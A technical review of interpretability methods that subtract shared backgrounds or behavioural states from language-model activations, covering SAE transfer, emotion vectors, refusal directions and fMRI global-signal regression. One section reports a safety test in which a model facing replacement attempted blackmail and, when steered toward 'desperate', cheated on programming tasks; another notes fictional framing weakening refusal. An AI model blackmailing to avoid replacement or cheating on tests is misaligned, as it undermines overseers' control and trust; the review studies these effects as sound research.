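These results exclude tokens with extremely large activations, mostly start markers and newlines, which made up about 0.2% of tokens in Mistral's chat model. Including them cut the variance explained by the base SAE from 61% to 32%. The ordinary features transferred well, unlike the dominant signal. Further training on 5 million tokens largely repaired the SAE, whereas training one from scratch took 800 million. In the third model, Gemma v1 2B, transfer failed even without the extreme tokens, probably because chat training had changed its weights more than usual.

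Later Gemma models gave better results. *Gemma Scope* (2024) tested SAEs on 1,024 replies written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and SAEs trained on the base model raised the loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model. The paper suggests that chat training mostly re-weights existing features, which would change f and leave D largely unchanged. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that one SAE added 0.863 to the loss of Gemma 2 2B's base version and 0.886 to that of its chat version. Both increases are large, so the close match is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems.

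Some research already depends on this kind of transfer. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE on the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and used it to analyse conversations with versions that had received further training. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) avoids relying on transfer by training a crosscoder on both a model's base and chat-tuned versions to track which concepts shift or emerge.

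However, a chat model and its base model have different weights, whereas a behavioural state changes while the weights stay the same. Kissane and colleagues also ran most of their tests on ordinary documents, which do little to prompt a chat model to act as an assistant.

### When a direction changes its meaning within a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the weights fixed and changed only the context. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with either answer filled in, and found a direction d that separated true answers from false ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. After that, false answers to new questions scored as true along d.

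This might have meant only that d represented the answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore refitted the direction on examples from both normal and opposite-day contexts, then replayed a published conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. The positions of questions about the model's consciousness reversed, while basic science questions stayed roughly where they were. The same happened in a conversation about chakras, where the model's accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

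An additive state can't explain the reversal. The researchers measured the separation between a true and a false answer as

d · x_true − d · x_false

If both answers share the state gs, it cancels. Subtracting it would therefore leave the reversal exactly as it was.

The remaining explanations are that the direction for truth changed, as in D(s)f, or that d represents something like "the answer that suits the current role", in which case D stayed fixed and f changed. The second fits better, because a conversation that reversed the truth direction should have reversed the science questions too. When the model played both sides of an argument about consciousness, the positions also flipped with the role. A story about consciousness that was clearly presented as science fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and the effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter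 version and small in the 4-billion one.

An analyst's label for a feature in one state may be wrong in another, even if the dictionary transfers perfectly. Steering along a single direction also had opposite effects at different points in some conversations. A direct test of D(s) would be to replay the same passage after two conversations that put one model in different personas, fit a dictionary to the passage in each condition, and compare the variance explained and the behaviour of individual features. None of the experiments on chat models or conversations described here included this test.

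## What has been found after subtracting a state or a shared background?

At least five studies have used nearly the same method to isolate directions for emotions in language models, subtracting a shared background from the models' activations. Fewer studies look for smaller signals besides a dominant one. Apart from the work on sparse autoencoders, the main example concerns refusal.

### Emotion directions in Claude

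For each of 171 emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Most of their measurements come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The topics were the same for every emotion, so subtracting the mean across emotions should cancel most of what the topics contribute. They then applied the neutral-text projection described earlier.

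The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, Sofroniew and colleagues varied only the painkiller dose that a user reported taking. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and gave each activity an Elo rating, a score used to rank chess players. Activities that made the "blissful" vector more active tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that made the "hostile" vector more active tended to have lower ones (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model along one vector while it processed half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale,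 that would take an activity from winning half of its comparisons to winning about 77%. Steering with "hostile" lowered the ratings by 303 points on average, which would take the same activity from half to about 15%.

Each steering push was half as long as a typical activation, which is large enough to disrupt a model in general. But across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how strongly each vector had tracked preference, a pattern that general disruption would not have produced.

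Pushes of at most a tenth of the typical length changed the model's behaviour in a safety test. The model played a company's email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail 22% of the time. Pushing it towards "desperate" raised the rate, and pushing it towards "calm" lowered it. A strong push away from "calm" often led the model to email the whole company about the affair. This did not count as blackmail, so a lower blackmail rate did not always mean better behaviour.

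The same two vectors had similar effects on programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. In a summary of the work, Sofroniew and colleagues report that steering towards "desperate" increased cheating. The model's written reasoning sometimes stayed calm and methodical, so someone labelling the state from the text alone would have missed it.

### A lasting state or a response to the passage?

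The emotion vectors influence several kinds of behaviour, as a behavioural state should, but there is much less evidence that they persist. Some of their activity carries over from one sentence to the next. In one experiment, a user said that a marriage had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. During the shared description, the early layers barely distinguished the two versions, but the later layers still did. The "happy" vector's activity differed markedly between the versions at the last token before the assistant's reply.

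Across eight prompts, the vectors' activity at that token correlated at 0.87 with their average activity over the start of the reply, compared with 0.59 for their activity at the end of the user's message. Over longer stretches, the vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. If Claude writes a story, they reflect the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's own afterwards.

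Sofroniew and colleagues also searched directly for a lasting signal. They generated dialogues in which a character had a stated emotion but hid it, or talked about something unrelated. They then trained a classifier on the activations to identify the emotion from 15 options.

| What the character does | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71 |
| Hides the emotion | 76 |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 39 |
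| Writes a story | 76 |
| Discusses other people | 83 |

*Accuracy on held-out dialogues, from Sofroniew and colleagues. Guessing would give about 7%.*

These scores may not reflect a lasting state. Accuracy was lowest for neutral topics, where the text offers the fewest clues, and the classifier had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. Testing on held-out dialogues could not reveal this because they came from the same source as the training data. On ordinary documents, the classifier's directions were only weakly active, and the passages with the highest scores had little recognisable emotional content.

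### Replications on open models

Valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is) organise much of the emotion space in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first principal component of the 171 emotion vectors tracks valence, and the second tracks arousal. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again wrote the stories, 205,200 in total, so the main change was the model processing them.

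van der Ben and colleagues used two smaller instruction-trained models and had each model read stories written by both.

| Study | Model | PC1 and valence | PC2 and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B, base | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

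*Correlations between the components of the emotion vectors and human ratings. The last two rows give the best result over all layers and both sets of stories.*

Valence replicates well. Arousal is less reliable. In both small models, its best correlation fell to about 0.2 when Apertus wrote the stories. Hollowell found that the correlation also depends on the list of emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions instead of 171, the median correlation dropped from 0.67 to 0.43, so he does not count arousal as replicated.

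In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation between PC1 and valence peaked in the first half of the network and then collapsed, although the overall arrangement of the emotion vectors barely changed. The valence information had probably moved to other components, so an analyst who followed only PC1 might have concluded that the model had lost it.

Much of this arrangement exists before the network does any processing. Hollowell repeated the analysis using only the stories' input embeddings, which depend on the words but not on their context. PC1 still correlated with valence at 0.48, and the pattern of similarities between emotions was close to the main layer's, with a similarity of 0.88. Stories about fear and stories about terror use similar words, so their vectors would be similar in almost any model. Arousal is the exception, with a correlation of only 0.18 in the embeddings.

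Neither replication involved steering the models. The best causal evidence from open models comes from *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that process both images and text. The researchers built vectors for six emotions from stories and from pictures, removed the neutral components, and added each vector while a model processed photographs of faces. In Qwen3-VL, this raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 on average and lowered that of the other five by 1.43. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

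The steering was also selective, changing the predicted emotion on 47% of the images in one test but the predicted gender on only 2%. Vectors from stories worked about as well as vectors from pictures, even though the cosine between the two kinds was only 0.15 to 0.31. Distinct directions in a model can therefore affect its answers in much the same way, so a successful steering experiment does not identify one direction as the state.

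### Results with and without the subtraction

Showing that subtraction helped requires running the same test on the original vectors, because a high correlation or strong steering effect may have been present before subtraction. In Claude, the main findings held without the neutral projection. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that the projection removed 18% of the variance in the emotion vectors and raised the correlation with valence from 0.68 to 0.72, and with arousal from 0.62 to 0.67. These gains are small for correlations based on 45 emotions. In the input embeddings, the projection improved the valence correlation but lowered the arousal correlation.

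*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* reports a much larger effect in two small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters). It derives eight emotion vectors from 7,417 labelled texts and runs each test with and without the projection.

| Test | 0.5B, original | 0.5B, projected | 3B, original | 3B, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions, one vector at a time (AUROC) | 0.616 | 0.883 | 0.611 | 0.891 |
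| Cosine between the valence and sentiment directions | 0.076 | 0.717 | 0.166 | 0.664 |
| Effect of steering along the valence direction | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.276 | 1.214 |
| Classifying sentiment from all eight vectors (%) | 88.7 | 88.0 | 90.7 | 90.1 |
| Extra accuracy lost when the vectors' directions are removed (points) | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

*Results from *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* The last four rows use tweets. The steering effect is the change in the gap between the log-probabilities of "positive" and "negative". The last row is relative to random directions, with changes of matched size.*

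The projection greatly improves the first three results and leaves the last two almost unchanged. In the steering tests, the valence direction had a larger effect than the strongest of 50 random directions only after the projection. This was true in both models, where the strongest random direction had an effect of 0.187 in the smaller model and 0.590 in the larger one.

The split is probably because the original vectors all share a large component. When an analyst uses one vector alone, this component outweighs the emotional part. A classifier that receives all eight scores can cancel whatever they share, so subtracting the shared component first doesn't help.

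The shared component may have been a sink signal rather than an emotional background. At the layers chosen for the main tests, a single principal component held more than 99% of the variance in neutral text. The 50% rule therefore removed only that component, and any threshold between 30% and 70% would have done the same. A component this dominant looks like the sink signal that Delisle and Tan found in a larger Qwen2.5 model.

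If it was the sink signal, differences in text length would explain the damage to the original vectors. The study averages activations over all the ordinary tokens of a text, so a value of 1,000 at the first token would add 100 to the average of a ten-token text but only 50 to that of a 20-token text. Emotions whose examples differed slightly in length would then get vectors that differed along the sink direction. The Claude and Gemma 2 studies start the average at the 50th token, which excludes the first token and avoids most of this problem. That may be why the projection mattered less there. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

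### What the cleaned vectors respond to

Researchers often decide what a direction represents by reading the passages where it is most active. Hollowell tested this method on the cleaned emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B, using 47,274 documents totalling 25 million tokens.

For 90 of the 171 vectors (53%), the token with the highest activation was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Numbers were the most common, and many were the digit in a placeholder such as "NAME_1" that had replaced a person's name in a chat log. Random directions peaked on such uninformative tokens even more often (66%), so part of the problem comes from looking at extreme values in this collection of texts.

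Related emotions also shared many of their top-ranked passages. Hollowell took the 20 highest-ranked passages for each of sixteen fear-related vectors, and the 320 entries included only 72 different passages. "Frightened" and "scared" had 19 of their 20 in common. Some overlap is inevitable because the vectors for close synonyms point in nearly the same direction (the cosine between "afraid" and "scared" is 0.987). Someone who read only the top passages could hardly have told the sixteen vectors apart, and Hollowell compares the whole group to a single detector for a racing heart.

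An emotion's own name appeared in 148 of the highest-ranked documents, but the peak fell on that name in only nine of them.

The problem appeared in cleaned vectors, so the projection had not prevented it. The projection can remove only the directions along which the neutral text varies, and Claude-written neutral dialogues probably don't contain many placeholder names.

The vectors still identify the right kind of passage more often than the right token. The text around a peak was usually emotional, and every vector was more active on its own stories than on ordinary text, by at least one standard deviation. The stories are an easy test because the vectors came from them. Pairs of vectors with similar directions also tended to be active on the same tokens in ordinary documents, with a correlation of 0.91 over all pairs, which is better evidence.

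### Smaller directions behind refusal

Work on refusal offers a different kind of background subtraction, in which the reference is an earlier version of the same model. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further to refuse harmful requests. They then fitted an equation that predicts each activation after this training from the activation before it:

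after ≈ W × before + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I and b would be zero. Subtracting I from W therefore removes what the two versions share and leaves a matrix that describes how the change depends on the input. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into perpendicular directions, ordered by the size of the change along each.

The largest direction predicted well whether the model would refuse, at least in the later layers. Even the best component taken from the trained model's activations in the usual way did not predict this well. The subtraction clearly helped here, because refusal was a large part of what training had changed but a small part of what the model computed.

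In the first ten layers, a single direction accounted for nearly all of the change in one of two training methods. More directions mattered in the middle of the network, with a peak near layer 20. To interpret them, Pan and colleagues traced each direction's activity back through the network and calculated how much each input word had contributed to it. At layer 14, the largest direction responded mainly to harmful subject matter. The smaller ones responded to the way a request was framed:

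- the second to words that set up a fictional or hypothetical scene
- the fifth to mentions of a chatbot's name, which are common in role-play prompts
- the sixth to wording typical of one family of adversarial test prompts.

Pan and colleagues also measured how much each of these directions contributed to the dominant refusal direction at layer 25. The largest score was 0.52, and the fifth and sixth directions scored about 0.09. The second direction, which is linked to fictional framing, scored −0.11, so it slightly weakened the refusal signal.

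Removing the sixth direction while the model generated its replies changed refusals for the one family of prompts that the direction had responded to. The model handled the other families as before. Removing the dominant direction at layer 25 affected all the families. This is good evidence that a small direction can have a specific effect alongside a dominant one. The evidence for the second and fifth directions is weaker, because their interpretations come from the highest-scoring words in a handwritten example.

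Singular value decomposition of W − I gives the same directions as repeatedly finding the largest component and subtracting it. But the subtraction is from a description of the training, not from the activations, so the method cannot find features that the model already had and that training did not change. The directions also have to be perpendicular, and the refusal directions that Joad and colleagues estimated separately for each category were not, so some of the smaller directions may be mixtures of several features.

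### Subtracting within clusters

A single background estimate can fail when the background changes how another feature appears. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) addresses a case of this. In unsupervised probing, the analyst searches without labels for a direction that represents truth. The analyst gives the model each statement twice, once marked as true and once as false, and looks for a direction that consistently separates the two versions. Subtracting the mean of each version first prevents the search from just finding the words "true" and "false".

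The search can still pick out an irrelevant feature of the text. Suppose half the statements end with an unrelated word. Let *w* be +1 when the word is there and −1 when it is not, and let *a* be +1 for the version marked true and −1 for the version marked false. A unit whose activation is *w* × *a* has a mean of zero in both versions, so subtracting the means changes nothing. The unit separates the two versions of every statement but carries no information about which statements are true.

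Cluster normalisation sorts the inputs into groups with similar activations and normalises each group separately. If the groups match the two values of *w*, *w* × *a* is constant for each version within a group, so subtracting the group's means removes it. The method made unsupervised probes better at finding the intended knowledge when distracting features were present. It does not distinguish what a model represents as true from what it represents as a simulated character's belief.

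Later work supports both the idea and the warning. Shafran and colleagues also replace one shared mean with many local means, the centroids of regions. Lampinen and colleagues found that truth scores depend on role, which shows why simulated belief matters.

### Has anyone run the full fly experiment on a language model?

The fly experiment combined the four steps in the table below. None of the language-model studies described so far combines them all.

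| Study | State measured independently | State subtracted | Remainder searched | Compared across states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaffer and colleagues (fly) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Yes, from the story instructions | No, only a shared background | No | No |
| Delisle and Tan | No | No, PC1 instead | Yes | No |
| Pan and colleagues | No, training stage instead | No, the earlier model instead | Yes | No |
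| Kissane and colleagues | No, model version instead | No | No | Between versions |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Yes, from the conversation | No | No | Yes, for chosen directions |

*How the closest language-model studies compare with the fly experiment.*

None of these studies removes a measured state and then searches what remains. The emotion studies have labels for the state, but they keep it and discard the background. Delisle and Tan do search the remainder, but the signal they remove is not a behavioural state.

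The assistant persona would be a reasonable test case for the full design, because another model can label it from the text. Researchers could estimate the persona's effect on activations from one set of conversations, subtract it from the activations in another set, and train a sparse autoencoder on what remains. To compare states, they could use the test proposed earlier and replay the same passage after conversations that put the model in different personas.

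They would also need to train a second autoencoder on the same activations without the subtraction, because the Qwen2.5 results show that a subtraction can change one measurement greatly and another hardly at all.

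## How can subtraction create false features or erase real ones?

Brain-imaging researchers have long argued about subtracting the global signal. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. Breathing, heartbeat and head movement affect almost every voxel, so many researchers use global signal regression, which averages the signal across all voxels and regresses that average out of each one.

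An influential 2005 study applied global signal regression to data from people at rest and reported two brain networks that rise and fall in opposition, one more active at rest and the other during demanding tasks. Murphy and Fox (2017) recount in *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity* that two papers examined the regression in 2009 and gave opposite advice. Each author had worked on one of those papers. The problem they disagreed about is arithmetical, so it can arise in any network.

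### Why some correlations must become negative

Let Sᵢ be the activity of unit *i* with its mean removed, and let g be the average of all N units. Regression splits each unit into two parts:

Sᵢ = βᵢg + xᵢ

The weight βᵢ is the unit's covariance with g divided by the variance of g. Because g is the average of the units, the weights average exactly 1. Adding up all N equations therefore gives Ng on the left and Ng plus the sum of the remainders on the right, so

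Σxᵢ = 0

at every moment. Murphy, Birn and colleagues, in *The Impact of Global Signal Regression on Resting State Correlations*, derived this in 2009. Multiplying the sum by x₁ and averaging over time gives

variance of x₁ + sum of its covariances with the other remainders = 0

The variance is positive, so the covariances must add up to a negative number, and at least one must be negative whatever the data. This constraint is exact for covariances, but correlations centre only approximately on zero because each also depends on the two units' standard deviations.

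Take three independent units with variance 1. Every weight is 1, and the first remainder is

x₁ = S₁ − (S₁ + S₂ + S₃)/3 = ⅔S₁ − ⅓S₂ − ⅓S₃

Suppose three independent units each have variance 1, and their mean is subtracted from each. Each unit then has variance 2/3, and any two have covariance −1/3, so their correlation is −0.5 even though the original units were unrelated. For *n* such units, the correlation between any two after subtraction is −1/(*n* − 1). With two units it is −1, which Murphy and colleagues obtained in all 1,000 of their simulations. With 1,419 units, the average number of cells per fly in the study by Schaffer and colleagues, it would be −0.0007, which is too small to matter.

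Having many units does not prevent spurious negative correlations if the units move in a few large groups. If 3,000 units form three equally large groups and each group moves as one, the correlation between groups after subtraction is again −0.5. In another simulation, Murphy and colleagues added a strong shared rhythm to some of 100 noisy signals. When only ten signals had the rhythm, the other 90 had a correlation of about −0.3 with it after regression.

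The effect can also ruin a search for local features. In an earlier example, three units had the same weight on a state, A and B shared a local event, and C had an independent event. Subtracting the known state left A and C uncorrelated. If the analyst instead regressed out the average of the three units, A and B would have identical remainders. Because the three remainders must sum to zero, C's would be −2 times A's, and the correlation between A and C would be exactly −1.

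Analysts of language models rarely subtract the mean across units, but they do subtract the mean across conditions. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the mean of 171 emotion vectors from each one, so the results sum to zero. If the original vectors were perpendicular and equally long, any two would then have a cosine of −1/170, which is negligible, but with eight emotions it would be −0.14. If the emotions fell into two equally large, tight groups, the groups would point in exactly opposite directions after the subtraction, even if they were originally unrelated. Opposite vectors for pleasant and unpleasant emotions are therefore weak evidence that a model represents them as opposites. The match between the first principal component and human ratings of pleasantness is better evidence, because subtracting the mean does not force it.

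Projecting out PC1 imposes a similar constraint because it forces a weighted sum of the residuals to be zero, but regressing on an external measurement, such as video of a fly, does not.

### The case for the regression

In *The Global Signal and Observed Anticorrelated Resting State Brain Networks*, the other 2009 paper, Fox and colleagues confirmed the arithmetic but disagreed about what it implies. The arithmetic requires some negative correlations but doesn't determine where they occur. They argued that the regression could not explain the location of the negative correlations or their consistency across people. The negative correlations also persisted when the researchers changed which voxels they averaged, and some existed before the regression. The regression also had benefits, such as making positive correlations more specific to each network and more consistent with anatomy.

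A correlation that appears consistently across people may still be false. People have networks of similar sizes in similar places, so the regression could produce similar false correlations in everyone.

Data without the regression are more informative, but the results are mixed. Murphy and colleagues scanned 12 adults at rest and correlated every voxel with one region of the resting network. Before regression, at most 0.59% of voxels in any person had a clearly negative correlation. Afterwards, an average of about 5% did. The correlation between the two opposed networks ranged from −0.51 to 0.62 across people before regression and averaged −0.71 afterwards.

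Murphy and Fox review studies that found negative correlations after other methods of noise removal, or after people had taken caffeine. In awake rats, both with and without the regression, activity in two connected regions was negatively correlated. In anaesthetised rats, it was not, even with the regression. Recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain showed some, but not all, of the negative correlations that appeared in scans after regression. Some of the negative correlation between networks is therefore probably real, and the regression exaggerates it.

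Murphy and Fox agree that whether to remove the global signal depends on the research question. They compare the brain to a pond on a windy day. The ripples that cover the whole pond show the direction of the wind, but someone looking for where a pebble fell may need to remove them.

### One difference can spread to other pairs

The regression can also distort comparisons between groups, which matters when comparing a network's remainder in two states. In *Trouble at Rest* (2012), Saad, Gotts and colleagues simulated two groups of brains with three regions each. The groups were identical except that regions 1 and 2 were correlated in the second group. After regression, the correlation between every pair of regions differed between the groups.

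The three-unit example shows why. If all three units are independent, subtraction gives every pair a correlation of −0.5. If units 1 and 2 are identical, the correlation between units 1 and 3 becomes −1. The true correlation between units 1 and 3 is zero in both cases, but after subtraction it differs by 0.5.

*The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons* (Gotts, Saad and colleagues, 2013) reports that, in real scans of people with autism and matched controls, global signal regression changed which correlations were largest and reversed the direction of group differences. In a similar comparison between two personas of a language model, a change in one pair of features could look like a reorganisation of the whole layer.

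### Erasing a real signal

Subtraction can also remove the signal that an analyst wants to find. Suppose a local signal ℓ and the state *s* both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The local signal is then

ℓ = 0.9*s* + √0.19 *u*

where *u* is unrelated to the state. Regressing out *s* leaves only the second term. This removes 81% of the signal's variance and reduces its typical size to 44%. If the recording also contains noise with a variance of 0.19, the signal goes from having five times the noise's variance to merely equalling it.

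The regression removes variance that a unit shares with the global state, whatever the reason for the correlation. The state might drive the unit directly, or the unit might have a separate function that the network uses mostly in that state. For example, a feature that helps a language model write apologies could lose most of its variance if the model apologised mainly while playing a contrite character.

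Murphy and colleagues showed that regressing out the global signal can erase a real response, using a signal they could control. Eight people watched a flashing checkerboard, which activates the visual cortex, and held their breath, which raises the fMRI signal across the brain. When the two responses peaked together, the global signal had a correlation of 0.61 with the visual task, and regression severely weakened the response in the visual cortex. When people only watched the checkerboard, the correlation was just 0.08, because the visual cortex makes up only about 4% of the brain's voxels, and regression did almost no harm. The correlation between the global signal and the task predicted the size of the change caused by regression almost perfectly (*r* = 0.98).

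The global signal itself may be worth studying. Murphy and Fox cite recordings from monkeys in which neural activity at a single site tracked the fMRI signal over nearly the whole cortex. *Topography and behavioral relevance of the global signal in the human brain* reports that the global signal's distribution across the brain varies between people, and that this variation is related to psychological function and life outcomes.

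Exact erasure can do more damage than regression. In the toy example from Tello Ayala and colleagues, it discards the two weakly related signals, whereas regression would remove only 9% of their variance.

### Labels that carry more than the state

A state label in text usually correlates with other properties, such as topic, format, wording, length and position in the conversation. Earlier sections described a classifier for "being tested" that had learned to recognise multiple-choice layout, and emotion vectors that may have differed because their example texts differed in length. Subtracting such a label also removes the other property and can add a state signal to units that had none.

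Suppose 90% of an analyst's distressed prompts are about money, compared with 10% of the calm ones. One unit has the value 1 on prompts about money and −1 on all others, whether or not the prompt is distressed. Its mean is 0.8 on distressed prompts and −0.8 on calm ones, and the analyst subtracts the matching mean from each prompt's value. On a new prompt about money, the remainder is 0.2 if the prompt is distressed and 1.8 if it is calm. The subtraction has made the unit's response to money appear to depend on distress.

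A crossed design prevents this by using every topic equally often in each state. The unit's mean is then zero in both states, so the analyst has nothing to subtract. The same approach works for format, length and position, but only protects against properties that someone thought to cross. Wording is especially hard to cross with state, because a state such as desperation partly consists of choosing certain words. A text that expresses desperation in neutral words may not put the model in the same state.

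When the label can't be crossed with the other properties, an analyst can test how well those properties alone predict it. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) did this when testing whether Gemma 3 4B registers contradictions and paradoxes. The 85 prompts came from 17 families, each with an incoherent or puzzling statement, three rewordings and a coherent counterpart. A classifier trained on the model's activations reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on families it had not seen (chance is 0.5). Prompt length alone gave 0.54, and counts of words and letter sequences gave at most 0.52.

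These baselines make length and simple wording unlikely explanations. But Lee wrote all the coherent statements as control counterparts to the others, so the classifier may have detected some other difference between the two groups.

Differences in activation vector length can also make features look specialised when they are not. At one layer, Lee found that PC1 held 92.2% of the variance and, as in Pythia-1.4B, almost perfectly tracked vector length. Scaling every vector to the same length cut PC1's share to 26.1%. Some of the SAE features that seemed to distinguish the categories were also strongly correlated with vector length (absolute correlations up to 0.91). If one state produces longer vectors than another, many features may seem to respond to the state when they only track length. Repeating the analysis on rescaled vectors is a useful check, although it discards any real information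 in the length.

### Slow signals that match by chance

Two unrelated signals that change slowly can easily rise and fall together over a short recording. Suppose each signal keeps a fraction *a* of its value from one token to the next and receives fresh random input. For estimating their correlation, N tokens are worth roughly

N × (1 − *a*²) / (1 + *a*²)

independent observations. With *a* = 0.98, a fluctuation fades by half in about 34 tokens, and 1,000 tokens are worth only about 20 independent observations. Chance correlations between the signals are then typically about 0.22 in size, compared with 0.03 for signals that change at random from token to token. A test that treated the tokens as independent and aimed for 5% false positives would produce nearly 80%.

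The risk grows when an analyst searches for groups of units, because a layer with 512 units has 130,816 pairs. If all the units changed slowly and were unrelated, several hundred pairs would still have correlations above 0.6 in absolute value. Subtracting a state does not remove these correlations, because the state did not cause them.

Shifting the labels in time, as the fly researchers did, shows how strong a match can arise by chance. To keep false positives for a single unit to 5%, the real match has to beat at least 19 shifted ones, and a short recording may not have room for 19 shifts that differ meaningfully from one another.

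For language models, an analyst can instead pair the activations from one conversation with the state labels from another, keeping each label at its original position. If the state and a unit both tend to increase over every conversation, they will also match in the swapped data, which shows that position could explain the result. A shift within one conversation would break up this shared trend, so the analyst would miss the problem. Neither method rules out a confound that changes with the state in each conversation, such as topic.

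### State effects that look local

The nonlinear traces that linear subtraction leaves behind can look like a specialised group if only a few units carry them.

Suppose the state's strength is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Most units follow it exactly, but three units are active only when it is positive.

| Strength of the state | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of a threshold unit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
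| Fitted straight line | −1/6 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| Remainder | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 |

*A threshold unit before and after regression on the state.*

The remainder keeps a quarter of the unit's variance. It is identical in all three threshold units and zero everywhere else, so a clustering method would find a perfect group of three. The group would also appear in held-out data, because the threshold is a real property of the units. But the group carries no information except about the state.

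An analyst can check for this by adding squared or delayed versions of the state to the regression, or by training a nonlinear classifier to predict the state from the remainder. Searching within a single state also helps, because the state's own effects should vary less there. A group that disappears in that search probably came from the state, but one that remains could still reflect differences in the state's strength that the label doesn't record, such as a fly's running speed or a persona's intensity.

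### Plausible features from random networks

Even when the subtraction works, the search that follows can produce features that look meaningful but reflect nothing the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They scored the features' interpretability much as Delisle and Tan did, by how well a written description predicts a feature's activity.

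In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random networks were about the same. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. This suggests that an SAE can find describable features as long as each word consistently produces similar activations, which happens even with random weights.

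The features did differ in complexity. In random networks, each feature tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as would be expected if they represented more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score is poor evidence of learned computation, not that SAEs fail on trained models.

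*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomizes parts of the SAE rather than the language model. Some versions fixed the dictionary directions at random values or kept them close to those values. Another fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each feature is active, at random values. These restricted SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on four common measures.

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
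|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classification from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

*Results from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.*

An SAE trained after subtraction therefore needs to be compared with these baselines as well as with an ordinary SAE. If subtracting PC1 raises the interpretability score, the new features are easier to describe, but they may still reflect the text more than the model's own processing. Comparison with the random baseline can't determine whether a single feature reflects that processing, because a trained network might well use a simple word detector that a random network also contains.

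### Which control detects which failure?

| Possible failure | Control | What the control cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction forces negative correlations | Apply it to simulated independent units or groups | Effects of structure missing from the simulation |
| Another property varies with the label | Crossed design | Properties that nobody crossed |
| Slow signals match by chance | Shifted or swapped labels | Confounds that change with the state |
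| Part of the state remains | Nonlinear classifier, or a search within one state | Variation that the label does not record |
| Any subtraction would give the same result | Remove a random direction | That the chosen direction is not the state |
| The feature fits noise | Held-out documents or animals | Errors that recur in new data |
| The feature depends on the SAE's starting weights | Several seeds | Errors that come from the data |
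| The feature reflects only the input text | Random network | That the trained network uses it anyway |
| Subtraction erased a real signal | Repeat the search without subtraction | Which of the two results is right |
| The network does not use the feature | Ablation | That the feature's description is wrong |

*Failures of subtraction and the controls for them.*

Removing a random direction is a weak control for removing PC1 because it usually removes much less variance. In a layer with 512 units, a random direction holds on average about 0.2% of the variance, whereas PC1 may hold over 90%, so a difference between the two results could come from the amount removed. A fairer control would remove other high-variance directions or make random changes of the same size. Even then, the test shows only that PC1 matters more than the alternatives, not that it is a behavioural state, since the sink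 signal would also pass and is not one.

Testing on held-out data and training with several seeds can expose unstable results, but a consistent mistake will pass both checks. The group of threshold units, for example, would reappear in new documents, and an SAE trained with another seed could find it again. Paulo and Belrose found that many SAE features do not recur across seeds, so the seed test is necessary, but a feature can pass it without being local.

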